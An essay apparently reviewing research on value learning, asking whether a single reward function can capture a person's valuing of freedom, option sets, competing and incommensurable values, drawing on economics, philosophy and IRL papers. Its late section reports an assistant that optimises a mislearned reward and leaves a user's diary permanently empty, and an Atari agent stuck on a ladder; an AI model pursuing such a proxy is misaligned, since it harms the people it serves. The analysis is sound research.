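A harder problem is the number of possible option sets. If each of 20 destinations may or may not be reachable, there are more than a million sets. If the reward function has a separate number for each set, watching the woman choose the town with three roads open reveals nothing about what she would do with one road open. The designer therefore needs a rule for how an option set's value depends on what is in it, such as 1 point for each destination, even though the designer wanted IRL to find out how she values her options.

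Skalse and Abate sketch another approach, in which the reward depends on how well the agent could do at certain side tasks, called affordances. While the agent pursues its main task, it keeps estimating how much reward it could get at each side task from its current state. For the instruction about returning to the start, the side task gives 1 point for getting there, and the agent's main reward falls to zero in any state from which it can't get back. In the woman's case, the side tasks would be reaching the lake, the market and the quarry. Each could add about a point to the town's reward while its road was open and nothing once the road had closed.

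This would solve the problem of the old map, because the agent would learn which roads were open. Skalse and Abate expect the method to find the best policy in small environments, but they left building and testing it to others. The designer still has to choose the side tasks and decide how much each one should count. Someone also has to supply the modal reward, and learning one from a person's behaviour is a separate problem.

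### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

The woman with the three roads counts her options. In Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, two economists asked what rule one should use to say which of two option sets gives a person more freedom. They proposed three axioms:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations. If two option sets contain one option each, they give the same freedom.
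2. Strict monotonicity. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they rank.

In symbols, following Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, with ≽ for "gives at least as much freedom as", ≻ for "gives more" and ~ for a tie:

- {x} ~ {y}
- {x, y} ≻ {y}, if x and y are different
- A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, if z is in neither A nor B

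The only sensible ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts options. Suppose one person can go to the lake or the market, and another can go to the quarry or a landfill site. By the no-choice axiom, the lake alone ties with the quarry alone. By independence, they still tie when the market is added to both, so {lake, market} ties with {quarry, market}. Likewise, the market alone ties with the landfill site alone, and adding the quarry to both shows that {quarry, market} ties with {quarry, landfill site}. The two people therefore have equal freedom under these axioms. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Strict monotonicity and independence then put every larger set above every smaller one.

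In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakens the axioms in turn to see how much each contributes. Requiring only that a second option never reduces freedom leaves two possible rules, counting the options or treating all option sets as equally free. If independence is also limited to adding options, not removing them, a third rule is possible, which counts options up to some ceiling and ignores the rest. That might describe someone who wants a couple of ways out of town but doesn't care about a tenth. All of these rules ignore what the options are, which is why Foster holds the no-choice axiom responsible for the result.

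Pattanaik and Xu were unhappy that their axioms led to counting, which they called a "naive principle". Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, recall Pattanaik and Xu's own counterexample. If someone can already travel in a blue car, counting implies that offering her a red car increases her freedom as much as offering her a train. The example also casts doubt on independence. A blue car alone ties with a train alone, so adding a red car to both should leave a tie, but a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars. The theorem is probably better evidence that one of the axioms is wrong than that freedom can be measured by counting options.

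Economists have tried several ways to stop near-duplicates from counting twice. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups, but someone must first specify which options are similar. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, considered the range of the options as well as their number. If options are plotted by price and speed, for example, an option that lies between existing ones adds no range.

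Basteck and Lojkine use the person's own preferences, rather than an outside judgment of similarity, to determine which options are distinct. They treat two outcomes as the same option if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. If she could never care about the colour of a car, the red car and the blue car are one option. This approach is attractive for value learning because it relies on her own preferences, but it requires knowing every preference she might have, and her past choices reflect at most those she has had so far.

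### Options worth having

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that the counting rule ignores what the options are like. Under that rule, someone choosing among three things she considers bad, awful and dismal is as free as someone choosing among three things she considers excellent, which Sen found absurd. As Foster describes Sen's view, the freedoms that matter are real opportunities to do and be things that people value and have reason to value, so one can't measure a person's freedom without asking what she wants.

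The hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues partly supports Sen. Participants preferred the longer list less often when the extra hospital was worse. A learner that gave every extra option the same positive score would miss this difference.

But a rule based only on quality would give no value to having options. Under such a rule, a person who can do only her favourite thing is as well placed as one who can also do a hundred other things. Foster describes several ways to combine number and quality. One is to compare the best options first and use the number of options to break ties, as some participants in the hospital survey seemed to do. Another is to average the two measures. A more cautious rule ranks one set of options above another only if the first is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and leaves other pairs unranked.

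Foster also considers a person who isn't sure what she will want when she chooses. One option set gives her at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might turn out to have. If she can have only one preference, this is the standard economic account. If she might have any preference, one set gives her at least as much freedom as another only if it contains every option in the other. Basteck and Lojkine prove a related result about rules that assign outcomes based on the preferences people report. They consider rules under which nobody gains by lying, and they assume that any outcome might be a person's favourite. One such rule always gives a person every option that another rule gives her exactly when it always leaves her at least as well off. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want more options.

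A value learner's predictions depend on which of these rules it uses. Two women might both value the town at 8. For the first, that total includes 1 point for each of the three roads, as before. For the second, it includes 3 points for being able to reach the lake, though she never goes there, and nothing for being able to reach the market or the quarry. If the market and quarry roads close, the town's value drops to 6 for the first woman and stays at 8 for the second. If the lake and quarry roads close instead, it drops to 6 for the first and 5 for the second. A learner whose state description includes only the number of open roads could not distinguish the two closures, so it would make wrong predictions about the second woman.

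The designer could instead give each destination its own weight and let the learner find the weights, as it found a weight for kilometres of river. Foster suggests a weighted count of this kind. The learner would have to observe the woman's choices with different combinations of roads open. A weighted count would also still mishandle the red and blue cars, because it adds as much for a second car as it would if the first weren't there.

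### When the other options change the choice

Sen also pointed out that a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer. A polite guest who sees one apple left in the fruit bowl takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Someone who chose between "an apple" and "nothing" by fixed scores could not behave like this, because the second apple changes neither score.

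The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but it still doesn't explain the guest's choices with the apples. Under that rule, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two options' utilities, whatever else is available. Suppose the guest takes a lone apple 20% of the time, so she is four times as likely to take nothing. With two identical apples, the rule predicts that she will take one of them 33% of the time. If she nearly always takes one, no pair of utilities for "apple" and "nothing" fits both situations.

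In another of Sen's cases, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If he invites her to have either tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She wants tea as much as before, but she has learned something about her host from the wider choice. A learner could explain this without a modal reward if it tracked her beliefs about him.

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may also depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts her in the most comfortable chair but unwilling to take it herself. An ordinary reward can represent this if it scores actions, such as taking the chair, but not if it scores only outcomes, because she ends up in the same chair either way.

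The natural repair in the apple case is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different acts with different scores. This is the engineer's reply again, with the option set included in the description of what the guest does. It probably describes her reasons accurately, since she does think about whether the apple is the last one. But a designer who can redescribe acts without limit can make any choices look consistent by giving every option a new name in every option set. Such a model would fit all the guest's past choices but couldn't predict what she would take from a new bowl. To get predictions, the designer has to decide which facts about the other options can affect the score. For example, the designer might decide that it matters whether an apple is the last one but not whether there are pears.

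Sen compares fasting with starving. A man who fasts and a man who has no food both go without eating, but the man who fasts could eat. An observer who records only meals can't tell them apart. If an assistant concludes from the fast that the man likes having an empty stomach, it may treat locking the kitchen as harmless. He would still not eat, as the assistant predicted, but he would no longer be fasting because he could not choose to eat.

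## Can a single reward function hold values that compete?

The woman who preferred the town to the resort traded options against pleasure at a fixed rate, counting one more open road the same as one more point of pleasure. A single reward function can represent two values traded this way. But someone else might refuse to give up any freedom for pleasure, or care about pleasure only once she had enough freedom.

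### Which trade-offs fit into one reward

Suppose a person has several reward functions, R₁ to Rₖ, one for each value. A policy then earns an expected total on each of them, and she has some rule for ranking policies by those totals. Skalse and Abate, whose work on modal rewards came up earlier, also ask when one reward function could replace the whole list and the rule. To count as a replacement, it must put all policies in the same order. They prove that if any ordinary reward function can do this, a weighted sum can:

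R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

where the weights w₁ to wₖ are fixed numbers.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's total is a linear function of how often the policy leads to each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The total is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If two policies have the same totals on every value, the person's rule must rank them equally, and so must the replacement. A linear function that stays the same whenever k other linear functions stay the same must be a weighted sum of those k, plus a possible constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining different people's utilities.

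The theorem rules out several familiar ways of reconciling values. One is strict priority, which ranks policies by autonomy and uses pleasure only to break ties. A very large weight on autonomy comes close to this but never matches it, because at any weight pleasure can outweigh a small enough difference in autonomy. For example, at a weight of 1,000, a policy that totals 2.999 in autonomy and 2 in pleasure scores 3,001, while one that totals 3 in autonomy and 0 in pleasure scores 3,000. Strict priority ranks the second policy higher.

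A person might instead rank each policy by whichever value does worst under it. If one policy gives (6, 0) and another gives (0, 6), they tie. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives expected totals of (3, 3), which she prefers to either policy. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss scores the average of the two policies, so it can't beat both.

Thresholds fail too, whether she counts how many of her values reach a minimum or requires one value to reach a minimum before she considers another. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

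Despite the theorem, an ordinary reward can still make one fixed policy optimal. The designer can give 0 points for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other. This is a problem for learning values by watching one policy, because such a reward fits the behaviour perfectly but contains nothing about autonomy or pleasure.

### Two people who agree until the price rises

Consider two people, L and T, choosing between ways of life. L maximises pleasure plus twice autonomy. T insists on autonomy of at least 3 and then maximises pleasure. (If neither option reaches 3, she takes the one with more autonomy.)

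| Options (autonomy, pleasure) | L's scores | L takes | T takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) or (2, 8) | 13 or 12 | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
| (4, 5) or (3, 8) | 13 or 14 | (3, 8) | (3, 8) |
| (4, 5) or (2, 20) | 13 or 24 | (2, 20) | (4, 5) |

A learner that assumes a weighted sum has to find w, the weight on autonomy. The first choice implies that 5 + 4w is greater than 8 + 2w, so w is above 1.5. The second implies that w is below 3. T would refuse (2, 20) only if w were above 7.5, so after two choices the learner predicts with certainty that T will accept it, but T refuses.

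Once T refuses, no weight fits all three of her choices. A Boltzmann learner can still fit them by treating some as mistakes. If the three choices come up equally often, and the learner can't give pleasure a negative weight, the best-fitting model gives pleasure zero weight. It predicts that T will take (4, 5) over (3, 8) about 69% of the time, though she never does.

In a single choice, the designer could fix this by giving a low score to any option with autonomy below 3. This is harder over a series of choices, because an ordinary reward adds up points step by step and T's rule depends on the total. The designer could add a running count of autonomy to the state and award the points at the end. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this kind of workaround can work in an environment where no situation ever recurs, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward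 wouldn't carry over to another one. The workaround also changes the rule slightly. T's threshold, as they define it, applies to expected totals, so she would accept a coin toss between autonomy of 6 and autonomy of 0, while someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum would refuse it.

### When neither option is better

L and T can both rank any two options. Economists call this completeness, meaning that for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A reward function guarantees completeness because it gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Many philosophers think some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

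Joseph Raz gave the example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses, of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly as good as each other, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the general argument, which she calls the small-improvement argument:

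1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. No reward function can reproduce this pattern, because the first premise would require it to give A and B the same number, and the second would then require it to give A+ a higher number than B.

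One objection is that the person doesn't know which career is better. Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. A sceptic could accept this about drinks and still think that careers have a correct ranking that people fail to see.

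Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think these are borderline cases of "better", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald". Chang thinks the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to someone very bad. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If no small step can make comparable things incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much like the argument that removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

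Designing a value learner doesn't require settling most of this. If the ignorance view is right, there is a correct weight to find. On the other views, if a learner outputs one exact weight, that weight is more precise than the person's values.

Raz also argues that part of having certain goods, such as a spouse's companionship, is refusing to treat them as exchangeable for money. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't take this to mean that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make anyone who took the money irrational. If he is right, a learner that observes someone turning down $10,000 would be wrong to infer that her price must be higher.

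### What people do when they can decline to choose

Most choice experiments force people to pick something, which hides any failure to rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they didn't know. More than 1,300 participants compared gambles on a dictionary's word of the day, such as one that paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The experimenters used each person's answers to estimate her preferences, then paid her according to the option the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. This gave her a reason to answer when she knew what she wanted and to skip the question when she didn't.

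In the main sample, 39% of people failed to rank at least one pair, but only about 3% of comparisons went unranked. Uncertainty about the odds explains little of this, since 36% of those who were sure of the odds also failed to rank some pair. When the same people had to choose, their choices formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) far more often. The pairs they had called equal or failed to rank can explain about a third of these cycles.

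Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that people's preferences are more incomplete than they report. They found that 95% of participants reversed at least one clear preference when they had to choose. That figure alone is weak evidence, because anyone who answers enough questions will probably slip at least once. But the reversals were most common on the questions that other participants declined to answer, which random slips wouldn't explain.

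Other experiments differ on how common incomplete preferences are. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants behaved in a way that one theory of incomplete preferences predicts and that models assuming completeness can't explain. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most people who put off decisions, incomplete but otherwise consistent preferences fit better than the standard theory does. But in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), the standard theory explained the behavior of up to 72% of participants well, and most of those people were indifferent between at least two options. People may also depart from the standard theory in other ways. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incomplete preferences and circular choices in the same data, and notes that the usual models allow for only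 one or the other.

Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles involved only money. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who failed to rank at least one pair rose to 76%. People might find autonomy and pleasure even harder to compare, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How a learner reads a hard choice

A Boltzmann learner cannot represent a case where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Suppose that Chang's drinker chooses coffee half the time, whichever tea is on offer, but always takes the more fragrant tea over the plain one. A learner that sees her choose only between coffee and plain tea will infer that she values them equally. If it then learns that she prefers the fragrant tea to the plain one, it will predict that she also prefers the fragrant tea to coffee, even though she still chooses coffee half the time.

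If the learner sees all three kinds of choice equally often, the best-fitting model predicts that she will choose the fragrant tea over the plain one 82% of the time and over the coffee 68% of the time, and the plain tea over the coffee 32% of the time. The true figures are 100%, 50% and 50%. The model can account for the gap only as noise in her choices. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, making a fully rational person choose between options she can't compare can make her look only partly rational.

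In 1959 the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak considered treating every inconsistent choice as indifference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes their warning that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Letting people say that they are undecided doesn't solve the problem if the model treats that answer as a tie. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) includes such an answer but writes it with the symbol for indifference and assumes that everyone has an underlying utility function. The difference between indecision and indifference matters when a machine acts on what it has learned. An assistant that models a clarinettist as indifferent between music and law will move her to law for an extra $1,000 a year.

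*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues against modelling incomplete preferences as complete and treating the mismatch as occasional random variation, because people's preferences also shift systematically with how the options are presented. Unlike random variation, a systematic shift would not average out over many choices.

### The case for ranking everything

The main argument for complete preferences is that people without them can lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version based on Raz's example of choosing between careers in music and law. A woman who has chosen music is offered a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. She can't say that it is worse than music, so she switches. She then switches to a slightly worse musical career for the same reason. Finally, she pays a small fee to return to her original musical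 career, which is clearly better than the one she has, so she has lost the fee and ended up where she started.

This shows only that she could lose money. Someone with circular preferences would want to make every switch, whereas this woman just has no reason to refuse the first two. Broome suggests that in choosing music over law, she also chose it over any worse legal career, so she should stick with music unless she rejects her earlier choice. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to stay with an option by committing to it.

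If the woman follows Broome's advice, her choices will look more and more like those of someone who can rank everything. Once she has turned down one legal career, she will turn down every worse one. A learner could eventually fit her behaviour with a single reward function, but the trade-off it inferred would depend partly on which options she happened to meet first.

A more practical argument is that people have to choose between competing values anyway, and their choices reveal a trade-off even if they couldn't have stated one. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a value on preventing a death by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. Machines such as self-driving cars also have to choose, because they can't constantly ask their passengers how much comfort to give up for safety.

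This argument is strong when the aim is to predict people or to act quickly, but weaker when the machine is supposed to do what is good for someone. Nielsen and Rigotti argue that a choice someone makes while unsure is a poor guide both to her welfare and to what she will choose later. But they think forced choices probably reflect people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions, because people have trouble with so few of the comparisons.

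McCay, in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, presents incommensurability as a possible obstacle to AI safety. One reader replied that we should ignore it and act as if options are comparable whenever they might be, because if they aren't, we have no reason to act either way. That may be a good reason to use some ranking, but it doesn't help anyone decide which one.

### Principles that form a circle

Sometimes people's principles conflict so badly that no ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people. One comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It starts with a small population of very happy people and applies four principles:

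1. Making these people happier still, while adding others whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people were added, sharing welfare equally at a level just above the newcomers' doesn't make things worse either.
3. Making everyone in this large, equal population slightly happier is an improvement.
4. The small, very happy population was at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

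After the third step, everyone's life can still be barely worth living. The first three principles imply that this outcome is better than the starting point, and the fourth implies that it isn't. A reward function has to violate at least one of the four principles, because the number it assigns to this outcome can't be both higher than the starting point's number and not higher.

Eckersley proposes that machines leave some of these comparisons undecided. He proves that they must leave at least two undecided, because if only one were, the definite rankings on the rest of the circle would form a chain that settles it. A machine could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four principles, there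 is always at least one that the machine has a 25% or greater chance of violating.

Eckersley thinks learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because supervisors who hold these principles will give judgments that form the same circle. He also thinks existing systems misinterpret people who are torn, treating their uncertainty as a lack of information or their indifference as a sign that the options are about equally good.

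These results are weaker evidence about one person's values. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among wellbeing, freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results for fairness but none for freedom. Competing values don't necessarily produce circular preferences. L and T, for example, both trade autonomy against pleasure, and each can rank every option consistently.

### Agents that never find a choice hard

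*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) argues that AI agents built to optimise can't recognise incommensurability. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always has an answer, so no choice is hard for it. Engineers sometimes have the agent list every option that no other option beats on all values at once, but that list doesn't identify hard choices either. Options scoring (4, 5) and (2, 20) on two values would both be on it, even though the choice between them can be easy. Cases where the agent gives two options similar probabilities aren't a reliable sign of a hard choice either, since the options might be equally good or the agent might be uncertain.

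The data cause a further problem because, as Wang points out, a learner can't tell from a choice how the person made it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have already preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about it until she came to prefer it.

Wang's possible solution is to give an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, so that it has a preference only when they all agree. Suppose the acceptable weights on autonomy run from 1 to 3. At a weight of 1, (4, 5) loses to (2, 8) by 9 to 10, but at a weight of 3 it wins by 17 to 14, so the choice is hard. It stays hard if the second option's pleasure rises to 8.5, as in the small-improvement argument. But (2, 20) scores higher than (4, 5) at every weight in the range, so this agent has hard choices without having a threshold. It would still give up autonomy for enough pleasure, which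 T would not do.

Wang hasn't tested the idea and doubts that people could label hard choices for a machine to learn from, because telling incommensurability apart from indifference or uncertainty takes careful thought. That doubt may be too pessimistic, since Nielsen and Rigotti let ordinary participants comparing gambles report either indifference or an inability to rank, and the two answers followed different patterns. Participants took longest over the pairs they couldn't rank, and the gambles in those pairs tended to be far apart.

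Even an agent that recognised hard choices might not be able to resolve them as people do. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice could be hard even if the student knew exactly what each option would lead to. By deliberating, he could form a new preference and so change who he was. His earlier choices couldn't have revealed that preference to a learner, because it didn't exist yet. If an assistant used those earlier choices to decide for him, he would never get to form it.

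## Can observed choices show whether freedom is wanted as an end or as a means?

Sartre's student could not know what he would want once he had thought the matter through. Anyone in that position has a practical reason to keep both options open, even if she doesn't value having options for its own sake. So a person who gives something up to keep options open may want freedom as an end, or only as a means to whatever she will later want.

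### Uncertain tastes

Suppose that one restaurant serves steak and salad, another only steak and a third only salad. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who, contrary to the standard economic account, strictly prefer the longer menu to either of the shorter ones. He proved that, under certain conditions, they choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In the form that Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use, the value of a menu A is

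V(A) = Σ μ(s) max over x in A of U(x, s)

where s is a state of mind the diner might be in when she orders, μ(s) is the probability she gives it, and U(x, s) is how much she would then like dish x. The longer menu is worth more because she might want steak on one night and salad on another.

Someone who fits this model can make the same choices as someone who values options for their own sake. The woman in the earlier example gives the town 5 points for pleasure and 1 point for each open road, though she never uses the roads, and she gives the resort 7 points. A second woman gets nothing from the open roads themselves. She expects to want to see the lake in 10% of years, the market in another 10% and the quarry in another 10%, and she thinks the visit would then be worth 10 points. Each open road therefore adds 1 point to the town for her as well. Whichever roads the authorities close, the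 two women value the town equally and make the same choice between it and the resort.

A third woman might expect to want each place in only 5% of years and value a visit at 20 points, which also comes to 1 point a road. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind cannot separate people's tastes from their beliefs. To separate them, he lets the choice of menu depend on objective conditions, such as the weather in the case of the lake. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* applies a single theory both to people who are unsure of their tastes and to people who value freedom of choice intrinsically. Some economists would accept the instrumental reading. Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, mildly supports understanding freedom as flexibility.

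### Watching what happens to the options

After they arrive, the first woman never leaves the town, while the second goes somewhere in 30% of years. Ahn and Sarver build a test on this difference. Their first condition is that if adding an option makes a menu strictly better for someone, she must sometimes choose that option. They say that under this condition, options can have only instrumental value. The second condition is the converse. If she sometimes chooses an option, and not just to break a tie, then having it must make the menu strictly better. When both conditions hold, one set of beliefs and tastes explains both her choice of menu and her choice from it, and the two kinds of data together identify that set uniquely.

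Someone who pays for options and never uses them fails the first condition, but that doesn't show that she values options for their own sake. She may have misjudged her future tastes, which is how Ahn and Sarver would explain a diner who insists on a menu with salad and then always orders steak. Or she may rarely need the options, as with a fire escape. If the second woman's estimates are right, she has only a 3% chance of staying in town ten years in a row. That chance would be 74% if she expected to want each place in 1% of years and valued a visit at 100 points.

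Using an option doesn't show that someone values having it only as a means, either. A woman who visits the lake in 10% of years and values the open road at 1 point a year might get 10 points from each visit, or she might get 5 points from each visit and half a point every year from having the road open. A better test is to add an option she could never have reason to choose, such as a second lake that is like the first but dirtier. Ferreira and colleagues did something similar in their survey when they added a very bad hospital to a list of decent ones.

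In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) tested Ahn and Sarver's conditions on workers hired online to add three-digit numbers. One contract had a low target and low pay, another had a high target and high pay, and a flexible contract included both, typically paying $0.20 for 20 sums and $0.40 for 50. In the main version, 35% of participants would pay to have the flexible contract over either of the others, and 48% would do so for at least some targets and payments. People who paid to add a target were more likely to use it. Of those who used the low target and were not indifferent, 96% had preferred the flexible contract to the one with only the high target. More people wanted flexibility when they did not learn the size of the high target until after choosing a contract.

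These results fit Kreps's explanation well, at least for sums. They exclude the 48% of participants who failed a data-quality check, though including those participants raises the first figure to 43%. Dean and McNeill also compared groups of people, so they could have missed a few who paid for a target and never meant to use it. And probably few people would value a contract for adding numbers because of the freedom it gives them.

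A designer who uses the Boltzmann rule for a series of choices has already assumed that people value flexibility. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, show that in the usual version of this model an extra option always makes a menu better. Economists prefer to interpret each option as having its own unseen reasons for and against it, so an extra option adds a chance of something good. But the gain depends closely on how often the person uses the added options. With β at 1, options that a person uses with total probability q add −ln(1 − q) to the menu's value. For the three roads to add 3 points, a person would have to use one of them in 95% of years. A learner with this model could not explain the choices of even the second woman, who uses them in 30% of years.

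### Taking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a learner confuses means with ends. In one example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

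The error they study is to mistake a person's value function, wholly or partly, for her reward function. Let r be the person's true reward function and V her value function when she acts as well as possible. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − κ) r + κ V

for some κ above 0 and up to 1. Marklund and colleagues call κ the degree of conflation. At 0 the learner has the right reward, and at 1 it has mistaken the value function for the reward function.

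Their example has three states, which we can picture as a woman's weeks at work, free weeks and weeks on a trip. She works most weeks, which is worth 0 to her. If she asks for leave, she has a chance ε each week of getting the next week free. A free week costs her 1 point in lost pay, but she can leave on a trip only from a free week. The trip is worth M points and takes a week, after which she goes back to work. She can also turn down the trip and keep the following week free, as often as she likes.

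With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, if she travels whenever she can, an average cycle lasts 17 weeks, with 15 at work, one free and one away. She earns 20 − 1 = 19 points per cycle, or 1.12 a week, which is the best she can do. She does worst, at −1 a week, if she gets a free week and then keeps every week free. The value function is 0 for work, 16.8 for a free week and 18.9 for a trip. A free week scores nearly as high as a trip because the trip comes next.

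| Degree of conflation | Learned reward: work, free week, trip | Learned reward per week from travelling | Learned reward per week from staying free | Best policy by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −1, 20 | 1.12 | −1 | Travel |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.78, 19.9 | 1.22 | 0.78 | Travel |
| 0.2 | 0, 2.55, 19.8 | 1.31 | 2.55 | Stay free |
| 1 | 0, 16.8, 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 | Stay free |

An assistant that plans her time with the learned reward does perfectly well until the degree of conflation passes about 0.126. Above that, it keeps her diary empty forever, which is the worst possible result for her. A trip still scores well above a free week under the learned reward, but the assistant avoids trips because each one sends her back to work for about 15 weeks, while a free week can be followed by another.

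Theorem 1 generalises this. For any degree of conflation above zero, the best policy under the learned reward earns the minimum true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M at 20, lowering ε to 1/100 reduces the conflation threshold to 0.06, but getting it below 0.05 requires a larger M.

A learner could conflate reward and value through a very common method, in which a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and the learner assumes that she prefers the one with more reward. People probably also consider where each stretch ends. A chess player prefers a stretch that ends with the opponent's queen captured, even though nobody has won yet. Suppose the person judges each stretch by its reward plus the value function of its last state. Theorem 2 covers comparisons of single steps from the same starting state, such as moving from work to a free week versus working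 another week. The starting state's reward is the same for both steps, so her choices depend only on the difference in the value function between the two states she could end in. The learner attributes that difference to reward. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is a degree of conflation of 1.

This result holds even with unlimited data, and more comparisons of the same kind bring the learner closer to the wrong reward. The learner could not detect the error from these comparisons, because the wrong reward reproduces her choice probabilities exactly.

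An assistant that optimises this reward in the three-state example always earns −1 when M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3; proof in the extended version of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). With ε at 1/15 the bound is 1.08, so the assistant fails her even if the trip is worth barely more than what she gives up for the free week.

It is less clear how often this would happen outside the example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem where people can't often revisit the most rewarding states but can easily remain in unrewarding, promising ones. They prove this only for the three states in their example, and they think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in practice. With longer stretches, they expect the learner to recover some mixture of reward and value function. Their best real case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must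 climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the theory, since a player can stand on the ladder indefinitely but can finish the level only once.

### Counting the future separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the learner should also allow for what people expect to follow. They score a stretch that runs from state s₀ to state s_T by its bootstrapped return,

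r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

and apply the Boltzmann rule to the two scores. The learner fits r and V together. V here stands for whatever the person expects, and her expectations may be wrong.

Suppose the woman with the free weeks compares two stretches, "free, free, trip" and "work, free, trip". Both end in the same place, so the value function cancels and only the first week differs. A free week gives her one point less than a week of work, so with β at 1 she picks the second stretch 73% of the time. Someone who enjoyed free weeks for their own sake, at 1 point each, would pick the first 73% of the time. These comparisons therefore distinguish wanting freedom as an end from wanting it as a means. The single steps in Theorem 2 would not, even for a learner with the right model, because there the reward cancels and only the value function remains.

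Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works under two assumptions. First, some reward function must rank all possible futures as the person does, which rules out the woman with a threshold for autonomy and anyone who finds some futures incomparable. Second, the person must judge each stretch by imagining how things would continue from its end, always using the same picture of the world and of later behaviour. In that picture, what happens in the stretch must have only temporary effects, a condition that matters for autonomy because some losses of options are permanent. If both assumptions hold and r and V together fit all the person's preferences between stretches, then r is correct, even if the person's picture of the world is false.

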